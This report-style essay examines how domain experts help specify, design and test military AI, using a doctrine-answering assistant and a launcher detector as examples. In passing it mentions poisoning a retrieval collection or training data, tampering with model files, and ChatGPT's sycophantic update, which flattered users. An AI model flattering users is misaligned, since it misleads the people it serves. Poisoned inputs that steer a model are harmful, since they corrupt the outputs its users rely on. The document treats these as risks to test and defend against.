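# Domain expertise in designing and testing AI for national security and other safety-critical uses

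## What it means to specify, design and test an AI system for high-stakes use

Domain expertise is working knowledge of the field in which people will use a system, as distinct from knowledge of AI. Pilots have it in flying, and ward nurses have it in drug rounds. It matters a great deal in safety-critical uses of AI, where a failure can kill or injure people or cause comparably grave damage. These uses include identifying targets, analysing intelligence, diagnosing patients and controlling aircraft. Few engineers who build AI have done any of these jobs, so developers and their customers bring in people with domain expertise, called subject-matter experts, to help specify, build, test or score a system.

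Most of the public evidence on how to specify, design and test such systems comes from the United States armed forces, and a routine example from there illustrates nearly all of the process. The example is an assistant that answers questions using military regulations, technical manuals and doctrine (an armed force's written account of how it operates). When a supply sergeant types a question, the software finds passages that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. Tools much like it already exist. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that it was moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, which holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil, the department's general platform for generative AI. Over 1.6 million personnel used GenAI.mil in its first six months.

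A document assistant can put people at risk, though less obviously than a targeting system and only on some questions. For example, a sergeant might ask how far to keep fuel from stored ammunition and get a distance from a manual that the Army has since replaced.

### Specifying

A specification sets out what a system must do, for whom, under which conditions, and which errors its users cannot tolerate. "Answer questions about regulations" is too vague to be a specification. A usable one for the assistant names the users (for example, supply sergeants and staff officers, but not military lawyers), the documents (current editions only, with a rule for when a new edition appears) and the task (find the rule that applies, quote it, and give the paragraph number). It also ranks the errors. If the assistant finds nothing, the sergeant loses ten minutes. An invented distance could be fatal, and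 so could a correct distance given without the exception in the next paragraph. Somebody who has run an ammunition point can rank these errors in an afternoon, whereas a software engineer would probably have to guess.

The specification also sets the operating conditions, which are the range of places, weather, users, tasks and adversaries for which a system is meant to work. Weather hardly matters to the assistant, but the network and the user do. Its operating conditions might include a tired sergeant at a forward base who has a poor connection and types in unit abbreviations, and an adversary who has slipped an altered document into the collection.

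The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) singles out comparisons with people, such as "detects targets as well as humans", as requirements that sound precise but are nearly impossible to test. They don't specify whether the system must match the best people or average ones, at their peak or on an ordinary day. "As accurate as a staff officer" has the same problem. The guidebook also treats the use of AI as a design choice that doesn't belong in the requirements, which leaves open the possibility that a good search tool would serve a sergeant just as well.

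The department introduced GenAI.mil with much less specific instructions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told all its members to log in, learn the platform and work it into their routines immediately. DefenseScoop reported that several personnel found this instruction too vague.

### Designing

Designers then turn the specification into parts. For the assistant, the main parts are the data, labels, model, interface and fallback.

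The assistant's data are mostly the documents it searches. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets two requirements for training data. Soundness means that each item is a legitimate example of what the system will encounter, and completeness means that the items together cover everything it might encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve. By extension, a sound document collection holds only genuine documents that are still in force, and a complete one also includes the local orders and last month's amendments. Labels are the correct outputs that people attach to examples. For the assistant, an ammunition specialist might take several hundred real questions and mark the paragraph that answers each one, so that developers can check whether the search step finds it.

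Designers can train an existing model further on military text. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe how their Army analysis centre did this. During a large Army experiment in 2022, the centre used a small open model to summarise documents, and its analysts noticed that the output was poor on Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. They gathered more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and trained three successive models on them. At first they assumed that the text would need almost no cleaning, but for the third version they converted it into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs because the second version handled follow-up questions poorly. Those models were tiny by present standards, and current general-purpose models very likely handle the jargon better. People who knew the equipment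 found the original fault by reading the output, and that method is still useful.

The other option is to leave the model unchanged and give it the relevant passages with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. GenAI.mil offers this. When the platform launched in December 2025, CDAO claimed that the platform's retrieval and grounding in web search make outputs reliable and dramatically reduce hallucination (content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source). A tester would check that claim.

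The interface determines whether the sergeant sees only a number or also the paragraph it came from and the date of the edition. It also has to respect access rights. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026) reports that the AI on GenAI.mil inherits the user's permissions, though a user can still produce classified information by combining enough unclassified material. The interface also affects how much people trust the system. Some rely too heavily on automated advice and others dismiss it, so a design that suits one sergeant may mislead another.

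A fallback takes over when the main component cannot do the job safely. One common arrangement in the guidebook pairs a high-performing machine-learning component with a weaker one that engineers know to be safe, and adds an overseer that switches between them. In the assistant, the overseer could check whether every number in the answer appears in the retrieved text. If one does not, the sergeant gets a list of documents instead of a summary. The drawback is that testers must also examine the overseer and the switching.

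### Testing

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) divide test planning into four steps: identifying the tasks, their measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and the test points, which are the combinations to try so that the results support inferences about the rest. For the assistant, the task is finding a storage rule, and the outcome is the right rule with its exceptions. The conditions include phrasing, network quality and how recently the manual changed. Porter and colleagues argue that the same steps apply to AI, but that the standard techniques for carrying them out are less effective. One reason, according to the Pentagon's guidebook, is that a tiny change in the input can sharply change a machine-learning model's output. Another is that the model's failures may be scattered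 among its successes rather than found at the edges, where engineers of physical systems would expect them.

Much confusion about test results comes from mixing up the model and the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines an AI model as a component that produces outputs from a given set of inputs. The AI-enabled system includes the model and the software, sensors, procedures and people around it. To test the assistant's model, a tester supplies the correct passage and a question, then checks the answer. The model can pass every time while the system fails because the search step fetched the old edition, the screen cut off the exception, or the sergeant never opened the source. Conversely, a mediocre model may do little harm in a system that always shows the reader the original paragraph.

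A DefenseScoop reviewer found that GenAI.mil analysed data quickly and meaningfully but could not return the result as a downloadable spreadsheet, a mild example of a fault that testing the model alone would not have caught. The models behind a system can also change. On 1 September 2026 the Air Force Personnel Center reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the platform, and a result obtained with one model is weak evidence of how the same interface will perform with another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance, and urges testers to keep revising their metrics (CNAS 2025).

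Model tests are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The assistant's developer might run three candidate models through the same doctrine questions and keep the best. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, built a benchmark that would nearly suit this purpose. They started from public American doctrine and defence news, set aside 1,200 passages that no model in the project would train on, and had an automated pipeline generate 8,163 questions with reference answers. A second model turned these into multiple-choice items. GPT-5 then scored all the questions for validity, and the multiple-choice items also for difficulty. This filter left 973 multiple-choice items and 2,638 open questions, about a third of the original open set. Of those open questions, 363 concern conditions, constraints and exceptions in doctrine, the kind of question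 the sergeant asked.

A benchmark needs ground truth, the answer that scorers treat as correct. For the sergeant's question, it is the distance in the current manual, including any exceptions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models follow military doctrine, establishes ground truth by tying each question to a single doctrine source. A model drafted the questions, but the correct answers come from the source rather than the model's memory. People inspected every candidate question by hand, and several annotators independently reviewed a subset against the same sources. This works when the document gives a clear answer. Where two regulations conflict, or the manual doesn't cover a new type of fuel, a domain expert has to decide what counts as correct.

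Developmental testing is done while a system is being built, to find faults and check that the system meets its technical specification. A tester could ask the assistant the fuel question in fifty different phrasings and see whether the distance changes. If one abbreviation causes a wrong answer, the tester tries similar abbreviations. The guidebook recommends using each result to choose the next test in this way, because a system that performs well on average can still perform terribly in the worst case.

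Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish the mission with a system under realistic conditions. Here, a supply company on exercise would use the assistant to lay out a depot while short of sleep and working over a bad connection, and testers would then inspect where the company had put the fuel. The Department of Defense expects behaviour in a laboratory to differ significantly from behaviour in real use, and its guidebook says training should be assessed on representative personnel, which excludes engineers, contractors and "golden" crews.

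All of this contributes to assurance, the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. Besides test results, the guidebook accepts simulation, mathematical proof and records of how the developer worked as evidence. An assurance file for the assistant might hold the benchmark scores, the findings from the exercise, and a log showing how quickly new editions enter the collection. Together these might justify letting supply sergeants use the assistant to find storage rules, provided they open the cited paragraph, but they would not justify using it for medical questions.

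Little official guidance exists for this kind of system. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it would not govern the assistant. The 2025 guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

### Who takes part

The developer, usually a company, builds the system and tests it first. The programme office buys it. Under the 2024 manual, the programme manager must ensure that testers get the training data and the model's technical specifications. This depends partly on contracts, because a company may regard both as trade secrets. Test organisations plan the trials and report on them. Some do developmental testing for the programme, while each service's operational test agency must hold back test data that the developer never sees. The operational test office, the Pentagon's independent Director, Operational Test and Evaluation,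 oversees these agencies. Congress created it in 1983. The operational unit, here the supply company, lends its people for the trials and later has to use the system.

The last role is that of the official who accepts the risk. In a formal American programme, a milestone decision authority decides whether the system moves to its next phase, and commanders answer for how their units use it. Testers have neither responsibility; the Department of Defense gives them the job of informing leaders about capability and risk. By contrast, a consumer software company commonly builds its product, tests it and decides when to release it.

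### Two questions and four views

In the case of the assistant, specialists ranked the errors, marked the right paragraphs, settled the ground truth and judged the depot. They can do some of that work once and write it down. A model may be able to take over some of the rest, and some may need an experienced person on the spot. In 2023 the National Academies called the inability of data-driven AI to incorporate rich domain knowledge "the big issue". Language models have since absorbed a good deal of published doctrine, so the debate has shifted towards what the documents leave out and who can supply it. What specialists must contribute depends on the kinds of knowledge involved, from technical facts to a feel for how a unit really works.

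A software company can test a consumer product by releasing a version to some of its users, measuring what they do and fixing what breaks. This would work well enough for the assistant's answers about travel expenses, where there are many users, mistakes do little harm and people complain quickly. It works badly for the fuel question, because few people ask it, the sergeant cannot tell that the distance is wrong, and the first sign of the error may be an explosion. Both questions reach the same software on the same day, so classifying whole products as civilian or military does not determine where consumer testing is adequate.

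Supporters of four approaches to testing compete for money, time and the final say on whether a system is ready. One group would treat defence AI much like a consumer product, releasing it quickly and measuring how it performs with live users. Advocates of operational testing want real users to carry out the mission with the system in realistic conditions before anyone depends on it. Safety engineers would begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and use it to decide what to test. Others would have subject-matter experts write the test questions and grade the answers.

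## The kinds of specialist knowledge the work needs

Whichever of the four approaches a programme follows, it needs people with specialist knowledge, usually from several fields. One ammunition specialist could rank the document assistant's errors and check its answers, but a system that looks for enemy vehicles in aerial images needs about ten kinds of specialist knowledge, as simple arithmetic shows.

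### A worked example

Suppose a detector searches aerial images for mobile missile launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In a region with 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, it would find about 95 launchers and wrongly flag about 5,000 other vehicles.

- There are 100 launchers. The detector flags 95 and misses 5.
- There are 99,900 other vehicles. The detector flags 5% of them, or 4,995.
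- Of the 5,090 alerts, 95 are right. That is 1.9%, or about one in 54.

An analyst who spent two minutes on each alert would work for about 170 hours to find those 95 launchers.

The base rate is the proportion of launchers among all the vehicles. At a missile base where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, half of the same detector's alerts would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 95% would be right. Developers can't learn from the software what base rate the user will face. An intelligence analyst who follows that missile force can estimate how many launchers it has and where they go, and a regional specialist can estimate the traffic around them.

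The false-alarm rate also depends on what else is on the road. Suppose the detector flags 90% of fuel tankers, which are long and carry a cylinder, and 3% of everything else. Where one vehicle in 50 is a tanker, the false-alarm rate is just under 5%. Near an oil port where one in five is a tanker, it is about 20%, and only one alert in roughly 216 is correct. An imagery analyst who has spent years telling these vehicles apart can list the look-alikes before anyone collects test images.

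Developers can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. About one alert in seven is now correct, but the detector misses 20 launchers instead of 5. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy*, use a similar vehicle detector to show that the better choice depends on the mission. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the greater worry because they can overwhelm someone who has to decide quickly. Longer surveillance leaves more time to check alerts, and missing a vehicle may do more harm. Someone who has run both kinds of mission can judge how serious each error would be.

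Somebody also has to establish which vehicles really were launchers. Imagery analysts can do this, ideally with help from a second source, such as another sensor or a team that has visited the site. The analysts' mistakes matter more than usual because launchers are so rare. If they mislabel one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 as a launcher, the labeled data will contain about as many false launchers as real ones.

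### Mission, environment and adversary

People who know the mission and its tactics can tell developers what a unit will do with an alert, such as send a drone for a closer look or fire. The specification can then state how quickly the alert must arrive and how precise the location must be. Designers use the same knowledge to set thresholds, and testers use it to build scenarios in which launchers move and hide as real ones do. Without this knowledge, developers may put a detector tuned for surveillance on a reconnaissance aircraft.

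This knowledge can be hard for outsiders to get. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition is unclassified but has not been released, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. A contractor's engineers, or a language model trained on public text, could easily learn procedures that the Pentagon has since revised at least twice.

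Sensor specialists know what a camera or radar records in dust, snow or low sun, and at what range a launcher takes up only a few pixels. They write those limits into the operating conditions, tell designers which images are missing from the training data, and help testers choose sites and seasons. Without this work, a detector trained on summer images may be used in snow without having been tested in it.

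Physical knowledge can't fully predict where a model will fail, however. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing gives two cases in which engineers know where to expect trouble: aircraft behave abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links deteriorate sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine-learning models, no theory predicts where similar sudden changes will occur. A sensor specialist can tell testers to try snow, but can't tell them which snowy image will make the model fail.

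Unlike snow, an adversary tries to fool the detector. The Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, excerpted on the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* page, lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. A specialist in the adversary's methods adds these to the specification, gives designers examples of camouflage, and plays the enemy in tests. Suppose the other side puts out 100 decoys that fool both the detector and the analysts who check its alerts. Half of the confirmed launchers are then fakes, however well the detector handled ordinary traffic. The other side will adapt once the system is in service, so the specialist has to keep the list of tricks up to date.

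### Intelligence standards and the law

Intelligence Community Directive 203 of 2015 requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. This suggests that the detector's specification should require every alert to carry the original image, its date and a measure of confidence. Designers then have to keep these together as the alert passes through other software. Otherwise one doubtful alert can enter a database, appear in two reports and look like independent confirmation.

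Testers should check the model's confidence scores as well. Turri and colleagues warn that developers often leave these scores unverified, and that they are useful only if they match how often the model is right. If the screen shows "launcher, 95%" beside each alert but only one alert in 54 is right, an analyst who copies the score into a report misleads the commander.

The law of armed conflict imposes further duties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main ones: warring sides must tell civilians apart from combatants, refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and take whatever precautions they can to protect them. A detector may correctly find a launcher parked beside a clinic, but somebody still has to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military gain. Military lawyers can tell a programme which decisions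 to reserve for commanders, what information about nearby civilians the display needs, and which difficult scenes to include in tests. Without their help, a team might score an unlawful strike as a success because the detector picked the right vehicle.

Lawyers also review weapons before armed forces use them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

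Autonomous weapons may also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense guidebook describes two reviews. Before formal development starts, a panel must verify four things:

- Commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.
- The system will finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or obtain further orders.
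- The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to non-targets.
- The test plans cover realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

A second review, before a system is fielded, checks that the testing was adequate and complete. The reviewers therefore receive a lot of test evidence, and testers who learn too late what the reviewers want may have to repeat their trials.

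The Pentagon is under pressure to update these rules and complete reviews faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against any revision that compresses testing or reduces safeguards. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, under which lawyers should complete their reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance in November, so details may have changed.

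Testers can hardly produce results in ten days, though that may be enough time for a lawyer to read them. For a weapon that shoots down drones, the lawyer might need to know how often it locks on to light aircraft. The testers can answer promptly only if the lawyer asked while they were planning the trials.

International rules may change too. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2026 agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Existing law applies to these weapons, but a programme that starts now could face additional rules before it delivers anything.

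### Users, attackers and accidents

Human-factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines. In the worked example, an operator dismisses about 53 false alerts for every real one, and may well start dismissing the real ones too. The specialist would add a limit on alerts per hour to the specification and help designers rank the alerts. Testers would need trials in which launchers are as rare as they are in the field, because an operator who sees one in every second image has no reason to stop looking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that Directive 3000.09 also requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators".

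The operator's job may change. NDTV describes a revised targeting doctrine in which the Pentagon envisions moving from systems where a person initiates an action to systems where AI initiates it and a person monitors. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. People are generally poor at watching for rare errors over long periods, so a trial in which operators make each decision would be a poor test of how well they monitor.

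Cyber security specialists consider how an attacker could corrupt the system itself, for example by adding mislabelled images to the training data, replacing the model file or sending false alerts over the network. The specification therefore needs to define who may change what, designers need to protect the data and updates, and testers need to attack the whole system. Otherwise, a detector could pass every image test and still fail in service because of one tampered update. AI tools that write software can also introduce errors. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. It also requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety.

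Safety engineers look for accidents that could happen without enemy action. They start with a hazard analysis, specify the failures that a system must survive, help design the fallbacks and ask testers to cause those failures. For example, a frozen video feed could keep showing a launcher after the real one has driven away. A team that tests only the detector would miss this, because the detector's output is correct for the image it received.

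*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A joint task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments, approved safeguards and threat intelligence. Sharing that work makes sense for hardware, where a new explosive charge is clearly a material change. Retraining a model is harder to judge, because the model can keep the same name and screen but fail on different images than before. Whoever decides whether retraining counts as a material change needs to understand both safety and AI.

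### Statistics and the history of the data

Statisticians work out how much confidence a test result justifies. If the detector finds 19 of 20 launchers in a trial, a programme without a statistician may treat the 95% score as proven, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. A statistician can help the programme write requirements with a margin of error, keep training and test data separate, and decide how many launchers and conditions a trial needs.

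A statistician who knows only conventional systems can also misjudge a machine-learning system. The standard method, design of experiments, uses results from a chosen set of conditions to estimate performance in the conditions between them. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the method assumes performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next, so it tends to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are. Testers can still use it to measure average performance, but they need to search separately for the worst cases.

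Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to them. If every image of a launcher came from one exercise ground, the detector may have learned to recognise the gravel there instead of the launcher. Turri and colleagues point out that testers who can't see the provenance of training data will struggle to detect bias or to know which unusual cases to test. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends data cards, which summarise the sources and processing of the data, and model cards, which record a model's intended uses and known shortcomings.

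Security classification determines who may see the data and where the system may run. It affects even routine work. Under the instruction that MeriTalk describes, developers may not put non-public information into generative AI tools unless the tools are on the department's own systems and approved for its personnel. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. For the launcher detector, a classification specialist would say early who may label the images and which networks may carry the alerts. A team that asks late could finish the detector before learning that the unit has no network cleared to run it.

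The table applies all ten kinds of knowledge to the launcher detector.

| Knowledge | Specifying | Designing | Testing | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and tactics | Use of each alert, cost of each error | Thresholds | Realistic missions | A good detector for the wrong job |
| Sensors and environment | Range, weather and light | Images of missing conditions | Sites and seasons | Failure in the first snow |
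| Adversary | Decoys, jamming and camouflage | Examples of deception | An active opponent | Decoys on the list of confirmed launchers |
| Intelligence standards | Evidence attached to every alert | Links to the original image | Confidence scores against results | One doubtful alert that looks like two sources |
| Law of armed conflict | Decisions reserved for commanders | Information about nearby civilians | Legally difficult scenes | Unlawful strikes scored as successes |
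| Human factors | Limit on alerts per hour | Ranking and display of alerts | Rare targets, tired operators | Operators who dismiss real alerts |
| Cyber security | Rights to change data and models | Protected data and updates | Attacks on the whole system | A tampered model in service |
| Safety engineering | Failures the system must survive | Fallbacks | Deliberate faults | An accident nobody looked for |
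| Statistics and test design | Requirements with margins of error | Separate training and test data | Sample sizes and test points | Too much faith in 20 launchers |
| Provenance and classification | Permitted sources, users and networks | Records of data and versions | Checks for gaps in the data | Hidden bias, or a system the unit may not run |

### The AI test specialist

The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Workforce Framework* lists the tasks, knowledge and skills expected in each of 74 work roles, including that of AI test and evaluation specialist. Slides from a session at an AFCEA (2026) event in April still include the role, alongside ten other data and AI roles.

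The core list in the Department of Defense's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* has 67 items: 24 tasks, 30 areas of knowledge, 11 skills and 2 abilities. The specialist has to run statistical hypothesis tests, build assurance cases for commanders and buyers, test how users interact with AI, and try adversarial attacks in operationally realistic environments. The areas of knowledge include machine-learning theory, cyber security law and types of cloud computing.

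Another eight items are listed as "additional", including knowledge of the organisation's mission and knowledge of safety standards such as those for aircraft software. Neither list includes the law of armed conflict, sensors or intelligence analysis.

This is a demanding job even without them, and no one person could reasonably be expected to know everything in the table. The list covers AI, testing and cyber security thoroughly, but the specialist would have to get most of the domain expertise from other people. One of the core skills is translating operational requirements into testing requirements. For the launcher detector, the specialist could work out that one alert in 54 is right, but only after somebody else had supplied the base rate of one in 1,000. The armed forces would still need domain experts even if they could hire enough of these specialists.

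### What happened when a team borrowed its expertise

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, studied a team that had to borrow expertise in this way. One of the researchers joined three developers at a private American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. The team was building a chatbot to advise the university's instructors on teaching, and the domain experts were consultants who already gave such advice in person. The researcher observed the work for 70.8 hours, read the team's messages and documents, and interviewed developers and experts. Teaching advice is very different from targeting, but few studies have followed such a team from day to day.

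The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because recording could have discouraged instructors and damaged the trust the service depended on. A small set of staged conversations produced too little material and needed a lot of cleaning. The team then built a simulated instructor that asked questions in a chat window, and 18 experts wrote replies, producing more than 130 dialogues. That was still too few to train the model, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style. They had no time to evaluate them before training.

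The team had similar trouble with evaluation. It wanted to use a model-based grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers in place of a person, and needed criteria for the grader to apply. The developers drafted criteria from advice they found online, but the draft was too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve it. Several experts found the task confusing and kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One had trouble remembering that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". The experts made only minor edits because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores.

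Later the team asked experts to score whole conversations, but this proved too tedious, so the developers took over, believing they had learned roughly how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the model grader's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, though its scores could still shift when they changed the prompt. The experts had supplied the examples and helped with the criteria, but by the end the developers and the model did most of the scoring.

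Fatigue and trust affected what the experts contributed. One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time before the questions became repetitive. Some worried about giving away their professional "tips and tricks", and experts said they would have been less comfortable doing this for a commercial company. This matters for defence because companies build most of the systems. A commander can assign an analyst to label images for a contractor, but the analyst may still lose interest or hold back useful techniques.

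Szymanski and colleagues recommend tools that capture experts' reasoning as well as their answers, for example by having them think aloud or demonstrate their work. They want developers to teach experts enough about AI to do the task, tell them exactly how the team will use their knowledge, and bring them back regularly to review the results, including any synthetic data. They studied one team at one institution and did not follow the chatbot into use, so they can't show that these measures would have produced a better chatbot. Still, the difficulties they saw seem likely to arise elsewhere, and secrecy would make some of them worse. The team they studied could not record conversations about teaching, and recording a targeting cell at work would be even harder.

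### Why each side has to learn from the other

The confused experts knew plenty about teaching but lacked AI literacy, a working understanding of what an AI system does with data and instructions and how it fails. They began to grasp the grader's role properly only when they saw sample scores with the grader's explanations. An imagery analyst could have the same trouble with the launcher detector. A machine-learning model may recognise a launcher in one photograph and miss it in a nearly identical one. A human colleague would recognise it in both, so the analyst might see no point in testing both. The analyst might also remove blurred images to tidy up the training data, without realising that the detector will be given blurred images in use.

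Engineers need domain literacy, which is enough knowledge of the field to understand what specialists tell them and notice what they have left out. Turri and colleagues observe that most machine-learning projects focus on accuracy, which here would be the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly. The launcher detector scores 95% by that measure, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99.9% because launchers are so rare. An engineer who didn't know that could spend months improving accuracy instead of asking for a different measure.

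An analyst can learn in an afternoon what a threshold does, without writing code. The engineer could spend the next day beside the analyst, checking alerts for two minutes each.

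## The case for testing the way consumer products are tested

Officials who want to test defence AI much like a consumer product argue that this is faster and catches faults nobody would think to look for on a test range.

### How a company tests a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company tested updates to ChatGPT. OpenAI published it a week after an update went badly wrong.

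Developers usually make a new version of a model by trying many small changes to its training separately and combining the promising ones. They then run the result through offline evaluations, which are benchmarks that need no users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.

Experienced model designers then talk to the model, looking for anything that feels wrong but that a benchmark might miss. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". The company also runs safety tests, which can block a release. In early 2025 these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI has staff and outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming.

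The next step is an A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because the choice is random, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the version they use. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product. If the results are good, a company can release the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, checking for problems at each stage. The release can be quick, and OpenAI took two days to release the update that went wrong.

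After that, the company keeps watching complaints and usage. If there is a problem, engineers can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. They can also roll back to the version before the update. Both are fairly easy because the model runs on computers the company controls, so nobody has to recall a device or visit a customer.

### What a large number of users makes possible

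Suppose that 1.0% of users complain about the old version of a product in a given week, and that the new version raises this to 1.1%. That is one extra complaint per thousand users. Complaints also go up and down by chance, so the company needs enough users to tell a real rise from an accidental one. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real one (the power). The number of users needed in each group is then roughly:

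n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates.

- (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.
- The part in square brackets, which measures chance variation, is 0.00990 + 0.01088, or 0.02078.
- The difference between the rates is 0.001, and its square is 0.000001.
- 7.84 × 0.02078 ÷ 0.000001 is about 163,000.

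The test therefore needs about 326,000 people in all. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so about one user in 1,500 would have been enough.

A test range can't run nearly that many trials. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). If every mission counted as one user, the same experiment would take about 170 years. With a full year of missions split into two groups, testers could reliably detect a rise from a 1% failure rate only if the rate reached about 2.7%. Those missions also test many different aircraft and weapons, so fewer are available for any one system.

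But some military software now has as many users as a consumer product. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that over 1.7 million people have used the Pentagon's AI platform since its launch. About one in five of them would be enough for the test.

The Pentagon would still learn little about rare questions. If one user in 1,000 asks how to store ammunition, each group of 163,000 contains only 163 such people. Complaints among them would have to rise from 1% to about 7% before the test reliably caught the change. Even then, the test would miss errors that users don't notice, because a sergeant who believes a wrong storage distance has no reason to complain.

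### The argument for bringing this into defence

Supporters start with the harm caused by delay. Suppose a tool that warns convoys of likely ambushes would save two lives a month. Six more months of testing would then mean about twelve more deaths, so anyone who asks for the extra testing should have some reason to think the tool has a hidden fault that would kill more people. The proper comparison is with what the convoys do now, which may be to rely on a tired officer with a map. One speaker told the National Academies' committee that an AI system might perform so well that leaders would have to field it without fully trusting it or being able to explain it.

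Models also go out of date quickly. If a test programme takes a year, the supplier will probably have replaced the model, perhaps twice, by the time the report is finished. Soldiers would then go to war with a weaker model than the public can buy. An enemy could buy the newer model too, and may not spend a year testing it before giving it to its soldiers.

Finally, some faults appear only in use. The National Academies considered it certain that AI models would encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. If so, longer laboratory testing will not find every fault, and a force does better to discover the rest early, on a small scale, with engineers ready to fix them. Makers of self-driving cars already do something similar. Some of their cars record the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, and developers use those recordings to improve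 the model.

The committee endorsed a version of this idea under the name "field to learn". It wanted a certified team to do sufficiently rigorous bench testing before giving the system to users and improving it based on their comments. It also advised the Air Force to lean towards caution until it had more experience.

The convoy example assumes the tool would save two lives a month, but nobody can know that until somebody has tested it. It might save none, or lead drivers to relax on roads it wrongly marks as safe. Supporters can answer that a trial with a few convoys would settle this sooner than another year of laboratory work. That seems right for a tool that only gives advice and whose mistakes people will notice. It is less convincing for a system that acts by itself, or one that makes a deadly mistake only once in several thousand trips.

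### What the Pentagon and the White House now require

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, adopted much of this argument in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

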